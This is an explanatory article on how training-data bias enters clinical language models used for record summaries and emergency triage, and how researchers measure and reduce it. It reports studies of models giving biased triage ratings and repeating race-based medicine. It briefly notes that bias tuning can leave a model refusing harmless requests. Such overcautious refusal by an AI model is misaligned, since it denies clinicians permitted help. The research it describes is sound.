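# Training-data bias in clinical language models: medical summaries, triage suggestions and clinicians' judgement

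## Language models that summarise records and suggest triage levels

A clinical language model is a large language model, either general-purpose or tuned on medical text, that people use on patient records or clinical questions. Many hospitals now use such models to summarise long records. Researchers are also testing them on triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. The models learn from text that people wrote, and medical text reflects unequal care. Training-data bias is a systematic difference in a model's output between patient groups, caused by patterns in its training text or labels. For example, a biased model might leave pain complaints out of summaries more often when the patient is a woman, or suggest a less urgent triage level when the patient is homeless.

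### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "the patient denies chest", "pain" gets a high probability, "tightness" a lower one and "Tuesday" almost none. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the choice is usually partly random, the same question can produce different wording, and occasionally different advice, when asked again.

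The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers that developers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, a program runs through an enormous collection of text and adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, it tries to make this quantity small:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

L is small when the model gave high probability to what the writer wrote. The formula doesn't measure whether a sentence is true or describes a patient fairly, so the model learns to give common phrases high probability even when they are false or unfair.

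After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not yet answer questions well. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task they want, such as records paired with good summaries. In preference tuning, people or other models compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and developers adjust the parameters to make answers of that kind more likely. Developers also train many recent models on problems whose answers a program can check.

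Hospitals seldom train their own language models. They usually buy access to a trained model and put the patient's record into the prompt, the text from which the model starts. Bias can therefore come from both the training text, which determined the model's parameters, and the record, which reflects what its writers chose to include.

### Summarising a record

A patient with a chronic illness may have hundreds of notes by dozens of authors, along with test results, medication lists and paragraphs that clinicians copied from one visit to the next. To summarise such a record, a model has to choose which facts to include and how to word them briefly. Either choice can mislead even when every sentence in the summary is true. For example, the summary may omit a penicillin allergy, and "complains of pain" gives a different impression from "reports pain of 8 out of 10".

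Emergency physicians often summarise a patient's history and present complaint in a sentence or so, called a "one-liner". In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, researchers had a model write one-liners for 99 encounters at the University of California, San Francisco, using notes from several earlier visits. Twenty-one emergency physicians then compared each with the one-liner a physician had written, without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, they rated the model's versions higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 against 3.21). Overall, they preferred the model's version in 50.5% of encounters and the physician's in 38.4%, and the rest were ties. Reviewers' comments suggested that the model included more information and used more neutral language, while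 the physicians captured more context but sometimes left out key details. There is therefore a real case for using these tools, and physicians' own summaries are an imperfect standard for judging them.

### Suggesting a triage level

A triage level is the urgency category that a patient receives on arrival. A model suggests one by mapping the patient's complaint, vital signs and history to a single category. Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the case warrants, which can delay treatment. Over-triage means giving a more urgent level than warranted, which takes staff and beds from other patients.

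Most American emergency departments (94%, by a 2019 estimate) use the Emergency Severity Index, or ESI, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least). The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four decision points, which the nurse takes in order:

| Decision point | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? | Yes: level 1 |
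| B | Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? | Yes: level 2 |
| C | How many types of resource will the patient need? | Two or more: level 3; one: level 4; none: level 5 |
| D | Are any vital signs in the high-risk range? | Yes: consider a more urgent level |

At point C, the nurse counts types of resource, so two different blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Tablets and crutches don't count.

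For example, a 40-year-old woman has had pain in the lower right abdomen for a day. She is alert, breathes normally and rates the pain at 5 out of 10, and the nurse sees no sign of a high-risk condition, so points A and B don't apply. The nurse expects her to need blood tests and a CT scan, which gives level 3. But her heart rate is 112 beats a minute. Point D requires the nurse to reconsider the level when an adult's heart rate is above 100, breathing rate is above 20 or oxygen saturation is below 92%, so the nurse may move her up to level 2.

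Much of this depends on the nurse's judgement. At point B, the patient reports severe pain and the nurse is supposed to corroborate it by observation, so a nurse who doubts the patient may answer "no". The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses assigned ESI levels with 59% accuracy. It also cites a study from the US Veterans Affairs system, which found that Black patients received less urgent levels than white patients and that the gap was larger among men. Past triage levels are an obvious source of labels for training a model, but a model that fits them closely will also learn their errors.

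Lansiaux (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, built a triage model by fine-tuning FlauBERT, a small French language model that encodes text but does not generate it, on what patients told triage nurses at a hospital in Lille. FlauBERT turned each complaint into a list of 768 numbers. A conventional classifier then combined that list with structured data such as vital signs to assign a level on the six-level French triage scale. Three senior emergency physicians set the correct answers by judging each case from the information available at triage. They initially disagreed on 155 of the 657 cases and settled those by discussion and vote.

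The system matched the physicians' consensus in 90% of cases, far better than the nurses, but that figure deserves little weight. Lansiaux also reports that accuracy was perfect on the training cases but only about 0.5 on the validation cases, a sign that the model had memorised its examples. The 657 cases were fewer than 1% of the department's visits in the period, and only four belonged to the most urgent level, so the study could hardly test for under-triage of the most urgent patients, which is the most dangerous kind. Lansiaux concludes that the system needs further work and outside testing before any hospital uses it.

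The other, simpler way is to put the case into the prompt of a general-purpose model and ask for an ESI level. The hospital doesn't have to train a model, and any nurse or physician with a chatbot can use this method.

### How widely hospitals use these tools

The best national figures for the United States come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which is based on a survey of 2,203 hospitals from April to October 2025. In 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) in some form, and 61% used it inside the electronic health record.

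An earlier, lower figure, that about half of US hospitals use generative AI built into the record, began as a forecast. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals had it in 2024 and that another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year, and added the two groups together. The 2025 survey found slightly more hospitals using it than forecast, so adoption by this measure roughly doubled in a year. The 77% is not comparable with the 2024 figure because it also counts tools outside the record.

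The most common application, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. Summarising was less common. Richwine and colleagues found that 33% of hospitals used AI to summarise the chart at nurse handovers, 26% to summarise it when a patient moved from another care setting, and 34% to write discharge summaries for patients. Some 54% used AI for clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations. That category includes older predictive models as well as language models. These figures are more than a year old.

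The volume of use is harder to establish. Epic, whose record system runs in over half of US hospitals, states that clinicians use its chart summary, Insights, more than 16 million times a month. Fierce Healthcare reported the same number in *Epic's AI scribe goes live* in February 2026. The figure is Epic's own count of uses and is nearly three times the November 2025 level. It does not measure how many patients the summaries covered or how often clinicians relied on them.

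In August 2026, Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first to go live with an Epic tool for outpatient visits that draws on the patient's record (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). In early September, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reported health system leaders' reactions to a new link between Epic and ChatGPT for Healthcare. Some hospitals build their own tools. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot) describes an assistant that finds and summarises record information entirely within a European hospital's secure network and was opened to all staff after a month's trial. Doctors also use AI on their own initiative. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 doctors in early 2026, 81% said they used AI of some kind professionally (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt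 as Generative AI Takes Hold*).

No comparable count exists for triage, which was not among the 16 uses listed in the hospital survey. UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts piloted a triage aid, KATE AI, from February 2023 and later extended it to seven emergency departments, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals*. UMass Memorial Health describes it as support for nurses judging how urgent a case is and looking for early sepsis. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the economics of another aid, TriageGO, at several US sites; some of its authors work for the diagnostics company Danaher. Both products began as machine-learning classifiers trained on past emergency visits, so their spread is weak evidence about the use of large language models for triage.

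### Error, bias and justified difference

Suppose a model drops a drug allergy from 3 in every 100 summaries. If the rate is the same for every kind of patient, the error is random, which is dangerous but does not affect one group more than another. If the rate is 1 in 100 for patients who speak English and 5 in 100 for patients who speak Spanish, the model is biased. With equal numbers of each, the average is still 3 in 100, so a test that measures only the average will not detect the bias.

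Some differences in how a model treats groups of patients are medically justified. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that older patients may not show the usual bodily responses to illness because of their age or the medicines they take. A normal heart rate is therefore less reassuring in an 80-year-old on drugs that slow the heart than in a healthy 30-year-old, and a model that rates the older patient as more urgent may be right. Homelessness can justify a different discharge plan, since the patient may have nowhere to rest or store medicines, but it does not justify treating the same chest pain as less urgent. Whether a difference counts as bias depends on the decision as well as the patient, so someone with clinical knowledge has to judge it.

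The published evidence does not always make these distinctions. In *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies and described bias as pervasive, most often by race, ethnicity or gender, although four studies found no significant bias. They distinguish bias that comes from the data from bias that comes from the model's design and training. As an example of the second kind, they cite a study in which Google's Gemini recommended strong opioids more often than OpenAI's GPT-4 did. This difference between two models is a bias in the sense used above only if it also varies between groups of patients.

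### From the output to the patient

A biased output does harm only when somebody acts on it, and how people act depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. This bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice. For example, the nurse with the abdominal-pain patient is inclined to raise her to level 2 but leaves her at level 3 because the software proposes it. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, a physician reads a summary that leaves out a blood thinner, does not open the medication list, and sends a patient with a head injury home without a scan. In experiments, clinicians have over-relied on models, but they can also overrule a bad suggestion or check the record.

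Unequal care in the past can therefore lead to unequal care in the future as bias passes from the text to the model, its output, the clinician and finally the patient. Bias can weaken or grow at every step, so measuring it at one step does not show how much there is at a later one. Research has concentrated on the early steps. None of the 38 studies that Suenghataiphorn and colleagues reviewed directly assessed bias that arises once a model is in use.

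## How training text puts bias into a model

Clinical notes may describe some groups of patients more harshly than others, and records leave out illness that clinicians never looked for. Textbooks and web pages repeat race-based rules that medicine has abandoned. When developers train a model on past triage decisions, it also learns any unfairness in those decisions. Researchers can seldom trace a particular bias to one of these sources, because the developers of the leading general-purpose models don't publish their training text. The clearest evidence comes from smaller models that researchers trained on data they knew.

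### From word counts to probabilities

An invented example shows how a skew in text becomes a skew in a model. Suppose a training corpus contains 1,000 sentences about housed patients whom a hospital offered a scan, and 200 about homeless patients. Each has the form "Offered a scan, the homeless patient accepted", with one of three verbs at the end:

| Verb | Housed patients | Homeless patients |
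|---|---|---|
| accepted | 900 (90%) | 170 (85%) |
| declined | 60 (6%) | 10 (5%) |
| refused | 40 (4%) | 20 (10%) |

For the sentences about homeless patients, the part of the pretraining loss L that depends on the verb is

L = −(170 log p(accepted) + 10 log p(declined) + 20 log p(refused))

The three probabilities add up to 1, and L is smallest when they equal the corpus shares of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. A well-trained model therefore gives "refused" a probability of 10% after "homeless patient" and 4% after "housed patient".

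Part of this gap exists because more of the homeless patients turned the scan down (15%, compared with 10% of the housed patients). The rest comes from word choice. When a patient turned the scan down, the writer used "refused" two-thirds of the time if the patient was homeless and two-fifths of the time if the patient was housed. A model trained on this text reproduces both parts of the gap without separating them.

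The way the software picks words can then widen the gap. Suppose the model is summarising the record of a patient who turned the scan down, and only "declined" and "refused" fit. If the software picks at random according to the probabilities, it writes "refused" for 67% of homeless patients and 40% of housed ones, as in the corpus. If it always picks the likelier word, it writes "refused" for every homeless patient and no housed patient.

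Real language models use the same parameters to make predictions for many different phrases, rather than storing tables of counts. When a corpus contains little text about a group, the model's predictions for that group therefore depend heavily on text about other people. Those predictions can be more or less skewed than the counts in the corpus.

### Unequal notes and missing diagnoses

Real notes do seem to differ in this way. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, counted words in MIMIC-III, a database of records from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. "Refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in notes about Black patients and 7.75 times in notes about white patients. All of Soetan's rates for Black patients are whole multiples of about 0.77, which implies a sample of some 13,000 tokens and only 20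 uses of "refused", so the comparison is uncertain. The counts also don't show how much of the difference comes from wording rather than from what patients did.

Missing information is harder to detect than harsh wording. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, cite research showing that physicians undertreat Black patients' pain, probably in part because they underestimate it. A physician who underestimates pain also tends to record less of it. Similarly, suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same heart condition, and clinicians diagnose it in 90 of the men and 60 of the women. A model trained on their notes will link the symptoms to the diagnosis more strongly in men. The 40 women without a diagnosis look like healthy women in the records, so adding more records of the same kind does not correct the error.

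A model can also predict unequal care correctly and still help to continue it. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to predict higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients, a pattern that mirrors real disparities. These predictions may be accurate if hospitals have spent more on white patients, but a hospital that used them to decide how much care each patient needs would repeat the difference.

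### Discarded race-based medicine

For decades, doctors used some standard formulas that included race. Older equations for estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, gave a Black patient a higher estimate than a white patient with the same blood test result, which made the Black patient's kidney disease look milder. Kidney specialists have since dropped the adjustment, but many older texts still contain it. The training loss gives a sentence from an outdated textbook the same weight as one from a current guideline.

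Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, tested whether commercial models still repeated such rules. Physicians wrote nine questions about race-based formulas and common false beliefs. Between May and August 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each question five times, and two physicians checked every answer.

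All four models gave false information about differences in skin thickness between Black and white people. They also gave race-based answers when asked how to calculate the lung capacity of a Black man or woman, but none did when the question left out race. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes included race in the calculation of kidney function (eGFR) even when the question did not mention race. Some answers justified this with a false claim about Black people's muscle mass.

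Yet every model rejected the idea that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have corrected answers on notorious topics, but they could not check this because the companies did not disclose their training methods. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the results are evidence of how old medical text can affect a model, not of how current models behave.

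### Stereotyped patients

Some diseases are more common in certain groups, and a model can exaggerate the difference. Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 for this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in January 2024. They had the model write short invented patient cases for a range of conditions, and compared the patients' race and sex with US figures for those conditions. GPT-4 overstated the share of Black patients for conditions such as sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure.

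Docking, Li and colleagues repeated the test on two models that generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and reported the results in May 2026 in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*. They ran ten versions of the prompt for each of 18 conditions, 100 times per model, which produced 36,000 vignettes. All prompts specified a US population. The researchers counted a condition as misrepresented if a group's share of the vignettes differed from its real share by more than 20 percentage points.

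| | GPT-4 (Zack and colleagues) | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions that misrepresented race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions that misrepresented sex | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median over-representation of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |

The table shows that reasoning did not remove the problem, but it is weak evidence that reasoning made it worse, because Docking and colleagues did not rerun GPT-4 alongside the newer models. In a sample of 20 vignettes, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text contained phrases such as "more prevalent in" when the model chose a patient's race or sex, but no figures.

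The skew may arise partly because the models always pick the likeliest option, as in the scan example. Both newer models consistently over-represented whichever sex has the condition more often. If 60% of real patients are women and a model picks the typical patient every time, all its vignettes will be about women. A physician asked to write one typical case might well choose a woman too. The vignettes are therefore good evidence that the models link diseases to groups too strongly, but much weaker evidence that they would misdiagnose a patient whose symptoms they were given. The pattern also varies by disease. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* examined cancer cases from three chatbots and found no general over-representation of Black or Hispanic patients.

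### Past triage decisions as labels

*Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a study from Bordeaux, gives the clearest demonstration of how hospital data can bias a model. The researchers fine-tuned four language models on real emergency department records, using the triage level the nurse had assigned as the correct answer. They then used software to change the patient's sex in the notes and compared a model's two ratings of the same case.

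The models rated women as less urgent than men with identical clinical details. Inserm's *Cognitive biases in healthcare* (2025), a press release from the French health research institute behind the work, reports that the model rated about 5% of the versions describing a woman as less urgent and 1.81% as more urgent, compared with 2.9% and 3.7% of the versions describing a man. The gap was wider when the nurse was a woman or the patient reported more pain, and it narrowed as nurses gained experience.

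*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, found a smaller effect. It covered 144,888 adult visits to the Bordeaux emergency department from 2016 to 2021, excluding visits at the most urgent triage level and those for conditions specific to one sex, such as pregnancy. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral NeMo, a general-purpose model with 12 billion parameters, on half the visits. The model's agreement with the nurses was within the range other studies report between human experts.

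A second language model then changed the sex of every patient in the other half. Two reviewers checked 500 of these rewrites and judged none a failure. The triage model changed its rating in 8.4% of cases, in the following directions:

| Change to the record | Less urgent | More urgent | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 points less urgent |
| Woman to man | 3.8% | 4.6% | 0.8 points more urgent |

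Overall, the model was 1.1 percentage points more likely to give the less urgent rating to the female version of a case than to the male version (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3). When the researchers trained and tested a model on MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the Boston hospital, the difference was 2.2 points. The average shift in Bordeaux was about a hundredth of a triage level, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider unlikely to matter for any individual patient.

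Several results suggest that the model learned this skew from the hospital's data. The skew was clear when a female nurse had triaged the patient and close to zero when a male nurse had, and the model's input included the nurse's sex. The researchers also trained a much smaller model from scratch on Bordeaux records alone, so it had never processed general web text. The two models were almost equal on one measure of bias, at about 1 point, while on another the small model scored 0.4 points and the larger one 1.0. The models also differ in size and design, which limits the comparison, but it suggests that hospital records alone can produce most of the effect.

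This doesn't prove that the nurses were unfair, because they can see distress and hear a patient's tone of voice, which the notes may omit. If men looked sicker on average than women with the same written record, nurses could reasonably have rated them as more urgent, and the model would have learned to use sex in place of the missing information. Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that comparing two versions of one case controls for differences between male and female patients. It does so in the test, but not in the data the model learned from. They propose settling the question by having clinicians triage the same notes again without knowing the patient's sex.

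Another reason for caution is that the model reacted strongly to the act of editing. When the researchers changed the patient's sex only in the notes, the ratings became more urgent by a net 10 to 12 points, whether they changed man to woman or woman to man. The small, consistent skew against women appeared mainly when they changed both the notes and the structured data.

### Inheritance or amplification

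A model inherits bias when it reproduces a skew in its training text, and it amplifies bias when it makes that skew larger. Balancing the text should reduce inherited bias, but the model may still amplify any skew that remains.

Soetan argues from an audit of ClinicalBERT that amplification dominates. ClinicalBERT, a model from 2019, fills in missing words but does not write whole answers. Its developers trained BERT, a general language model, further on MIMIC-III notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", hid one word and recorded the probability that ClinicalBERT gave to words such as "refused", "agreed" and "agitated". Soetan then compared each word's probability with its probability when the description was of a white man.

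To separate the two causes, Soetan checked whether each difference in the model was in the same direction as the difference in word rates between the groups' notes. Soetan treated a match as the model reflecting its corpus and a mismatch as amplification. For instance, "refused" was more common in notes about Black patients, but ClinicalBERT gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction to the corpus, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. Soetan concludes that most of the bias arose inside the model and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

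The evidence does not support that conclusion, because a difference in the opposite direction is a reversal, not an amplification. If ClinicalBERT had amplified the two-to-one ratio for "refused" to ten to one, this method would have classed the result as a reflection of the corpus.

The word rates are also the wrong comparison, because Soetan grouped notes by the race recorded in the hospital's database, while ClinicalBERT learned only from the text. Its predictions depend on how often "refused" occurs near words such as "Black", which the audit did not measure. Soetan acknowledges that the rates ignore context. BERT had also learned from general text before it was trained on clinical notes, so some of the bias may come from that earlier text.

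Because the counts are small, the rates don't reliably show which group's notes use a word more often. "Agitated" appeared 4.62 times per 10,000 tokens in Black patients' notes and 4.38 times in white patients' notes. The first figure corresponds to about six uses of the word, and with five the difference would reverse. The same is true of "agreed". These two words account for four of the nine contradictions that Soetan lists individually for Black patients. For "compliance", the paper gives two sets of rates that show opposite differences. The audit shows that ClinicalBERT's predictions change with a patient's stated race, but it doesn't show where the change comes from.

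Better evidence of amplification comes from the later stages of training, though it isn't medical. In a study at Meta, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the gap in quality between demographic groups. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward model in this study gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described the user as white or male.

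A constant bonus of that kind would do little harm, because the software compares only answers to the same prompt. A reward model causes problems when it scores different kinds of answers higher for different people. If it gives higher scores to a warm tone for women and a direct list of steps for men, training will teach the language model to answer them differently, even if its original training text did not.

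Differences between commercial models also suggest that developers' choices matter. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) found that five general-purpose models differed in the size and direction of their sex bias in triage. But the developers also used different training text, so the comparison cannot separate bias inherited from the text from amplification of that bias. Present evidence suggests that both occur, but how much each contributes is unknown.

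### Repairs during training

Developers can reduce bias through counterfactual data augmentation, in which they copy training examples and swap the words that identify a group. If they did this with the scan sentences, each group would have 1,200 sentences, 60 of them with "refused", and the probability of "refused" would be 5% for both. The swap would also erase the real difference in how often patients turned the scan down, and it could not add diagnoses that clinicians never made.

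Guerra-Adames and colleagues replaced gendered wording in the MIMIC-IV notes with neutral terms, deleted the sex field and retrained the model. The average gap between its ratings of men and women fell from 0.033 of a level to 0.0005, and its agreement with the nurses rose slightly. They did not repeat the experiment in Bordeaux. In other tasks a model needs to know the patient's sex, for example to consider pregnancy as a cause of abdominal pain.

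Another option is preference tuning. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, started from about 1,500 medical questions that did not mention the patient's race or sex. A teacher model, Google's Gemini, answered each one. The researchers then added a randomly chosen race or sex to the question and had the model they wanted to repair answer it twice. The answer closer in meaning to the teacher's counted as the winner, w, and the other as the loser, l. Training then made this quantity small:

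loss = −log σ( (β/|w|) log p(w | x) − (β/|l|) log p(l | x) − γ )

Here x is the question, |w| and |l| are the lengths of the answers in tokens, and β and γ are settings the researchers choose. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner's average probability per token rises relative to the loser's, and γ sets the target margin. Over many questions, the model learns to answer as if the question had not mentioned race or sex.

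Poulain and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two general-purpose and two medical. Before preference tuning to reduce bias, the medical models showed the most bias on almost every task. For example, the probability that OpenBioLLM, a medical model, would recommend advanced imaging differed between demographic groups by more than 15 points on 6 of 10 questions, and by 35 points on one of them. Tuning reduced the differences in decisions about pain treatment, specialist referral and imaging. In a triage task, which asked the models how far they agreed with statements about a patient, the differences after tuning were no larger than chance could explain. Accuracy on 500 biomedical questions did not fall much.

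The method worked almost as well when a model acted as its own teacher, so it doesn't require a less biased model. Demir and colleagues point out that methods of this type depend on a good answer to the neutral question, and that close matching also penalises harmless changes, such as a different pronoun.

To reduce bias, Demir and colleagues compare the quality of a model's answers instead of their wording. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. When it should not, training adds a penalty of ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average reward scores for answers to the two prompts. The reward model may score the two prompts differently, so the refined version of the method swaps the demographic words in the answers and scores both sets under the same prompt. They report that their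 methods narrowed the gaps without lowering overall quality, and that the models still adapted their answers when race or gender was relevant.

Most hospitals cannot make such repairs themselves. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that training-time methods need the model's parameters, which companies that sell access to a model usually withhold. Tuning even a small model with human feedback can take several specialised processors days, and tuning can make a model so cautious that it refuses harmless requests.

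Preference tuning may also suppress bias only when the prompt states race or sex outright. The training pairs that both teams used vary explicit words such as "Black" or "female". The model learns to ignore those words, but the pairs don't teach it to ignore proxy variables, which are details such as housing or insurance that carry information about a patient's social group without naming it. Soetan cites a 2024 *Nature* paper by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that models still made racially biased decisions based on a person's dialect after developers had tuned them to suppress open racism.

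Studies of medical records have found similar results. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested positive and negative versions of 32 patient details and found that they led to discriminatory triage. In French patient records, *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) found that models relied on stereotypes about social circumstances to make gendered decisions. But the sex gap in MIMIC-IV disappeared when Guerra-Adames and colleagues removed explicit mentions of sex, so proxies do not always carry a bias. Poulain and colleagues tested their repaired models only on cases that stated the patient's race and sex, so it is unknown how those models would respond to an address in a homeless shelter.

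## How bias is measured, and when a difference counts

Most evidence of bias comes from counterfactual tests, such as the Bordeaux triage studies, in which researchers change one patient attribute and compare the model's outputs. Two outputs can differ for several reasons other than bias, and a test can also fail to detect a difference that exists.

### Counterfactual fairness

The idea behind these tests comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols:

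P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the model's output, A is the protected attribute (such as race), X is everything else observed about the person, and U is the unobserved background factors. The left side is the probability of output y for the person as they are. The right side is the probability for the same person if the attribute had been a′. The two must be equal for every possible output and every value of the attribute. Because the definition compares probabilities, a model whose answers vary at random can still be fair if each answer is equally likely for both versions of the person.

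Leaving an attribute such as race out of the data does not necessarily prevent bias. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If people of a certain race also prefer red cars but are no more likely than anyone else to crash, the insurer will overcharge them without using race. In a medical record, the type of insurance can act as a proxy variable in the same way.

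A counterfactual test checks less than this definition requires. If the patient had been of another race, their housing, insurance and past care might also have been different, but researchers who swap "Black" for "white" in a note leave these unchanged. The test therefore shows only whether the output depends on the word. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone who applies the definition must first choose which alternative worlds to compare. For example, if doctors would have diagnosed a man's heart disease years earlier, changing the sex in a woman's record does not produce the record she would have had as a man.

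### Comparing scores and comparing text

Triage levels are easy to compare because researchers can subtract one from the other. But two summaries of the same record rarely match word for word, so studies that swap the patient's sex in care records need a rule for deciding which differences in wording matter. Many researchers use another language model to make that decision.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, tested how well language models agree when they act as judges. Three models read answers to mental-health questions and recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage symptoms at home, to seek care, or to get tests or see a specialist. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. A common minimum for human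 judges is 0.6, and the models averaged 0.118. Two of the judges agreed about 97.6% of the time on whether an answer advised tests or a specialist, but their kappa was 0 because almost all their verdicts were "no".

The judge models could also give opposite results for the same answers. As scored by one judge, patients who wrote with few details got more advice to seek care than patients who wrote with many. As scored by another, they got less, and both differences were statistically significant. These judges were fairly small models, and larger ones may agree more often. But a finding of bias in free text is still weak if it depends on a single judge that nobody has compared with human readers.

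### Flip rate and noise floor

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the output changes when the attribute changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 medical exam questions and compared six models' answers with and without them. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, a flip rate of 20.3%. Some of those answers might have changed even without the added phrases. The software also inserted the age of 45 when a question didn't open with a patient's age, even if the patient was a newborn, so some answers may have changed because the case contradicted itself.

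To interpret a flip rate, researchers need the noise floor, which is the share of cases in which the output changes when they rerun the same prompt. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 invented cases into "urgent" and "less urgent". When researchers change the patient from a man to a woman, 120 answers change. When they rerun the original prompts, 90 change. The flip rate is 12% and the noise floor is 9%, so rerunning doesn't account for about 30 of the changes.

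The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. The same 120 changes could split in any of these ways:

| Woman rated less urgent | Woman rated more urgent | Net effect on women |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | None |
| 75 | 45 | 30 more rated less urgent |
| 100 | 20 | 80 more rated less urgent |

When differences favour men and women equally, neither sex is worse off on average, but some individuals are. One woman may wait longer than a man with the same illness, while another woman is seen sooner.

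Sex can also affect cases in which the model's answer already varies between runs, so the gap between women and men can be larger than the 30 extra changes that swapping the sex produces. Suppose 790 of the cases always get the same answer and the other 210 are borderline, with the model choosing "less urgent" for 31% of the men and 69% of the women. An unaltered rerun then changes about 90 answers and swapping the sex changes about 120, as before, yet about 80 more women than men get the less urgent rating.

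Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, give the general rule. If p and q are the probabilities of "less urgent" for the two versions of a case, then

expected flip rate − average noise floor of the two versions = (p − q)²

Squaring shrinks small effects, so a shift of 10 percentage points in the probability adds only 1 point to the flip rate. A flip rate no higher than the noise floor therefore isn't evidence that a model is fair. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing the direction of the changes instead. If sex has no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and 120 changes would split at least as unevenly as 75 to 45 less than 1% of the time. This test can still miss effects that cancel out, as in the top row of the table.

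Researchers also have to measure the noise floor on the system under test, because it varies widely between decisions and between models. Bellibatlu and colleagues had a model take 16 invented patients through a series of decisions, from triage to prescribing, ten times each. Two runs of the same case differed on 8.7% of decisions overall. The figure was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

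Setting the models to always pick the most likely token removed the variation in three of the four that the researchers ran on their own computer. A model they accessed through a company's servers still changed 2.3% of its decisions. This setting also changes what the test measures, because a slight shift in probability can then reverse an answer every time. An audit should therefore use the hospital's settings.

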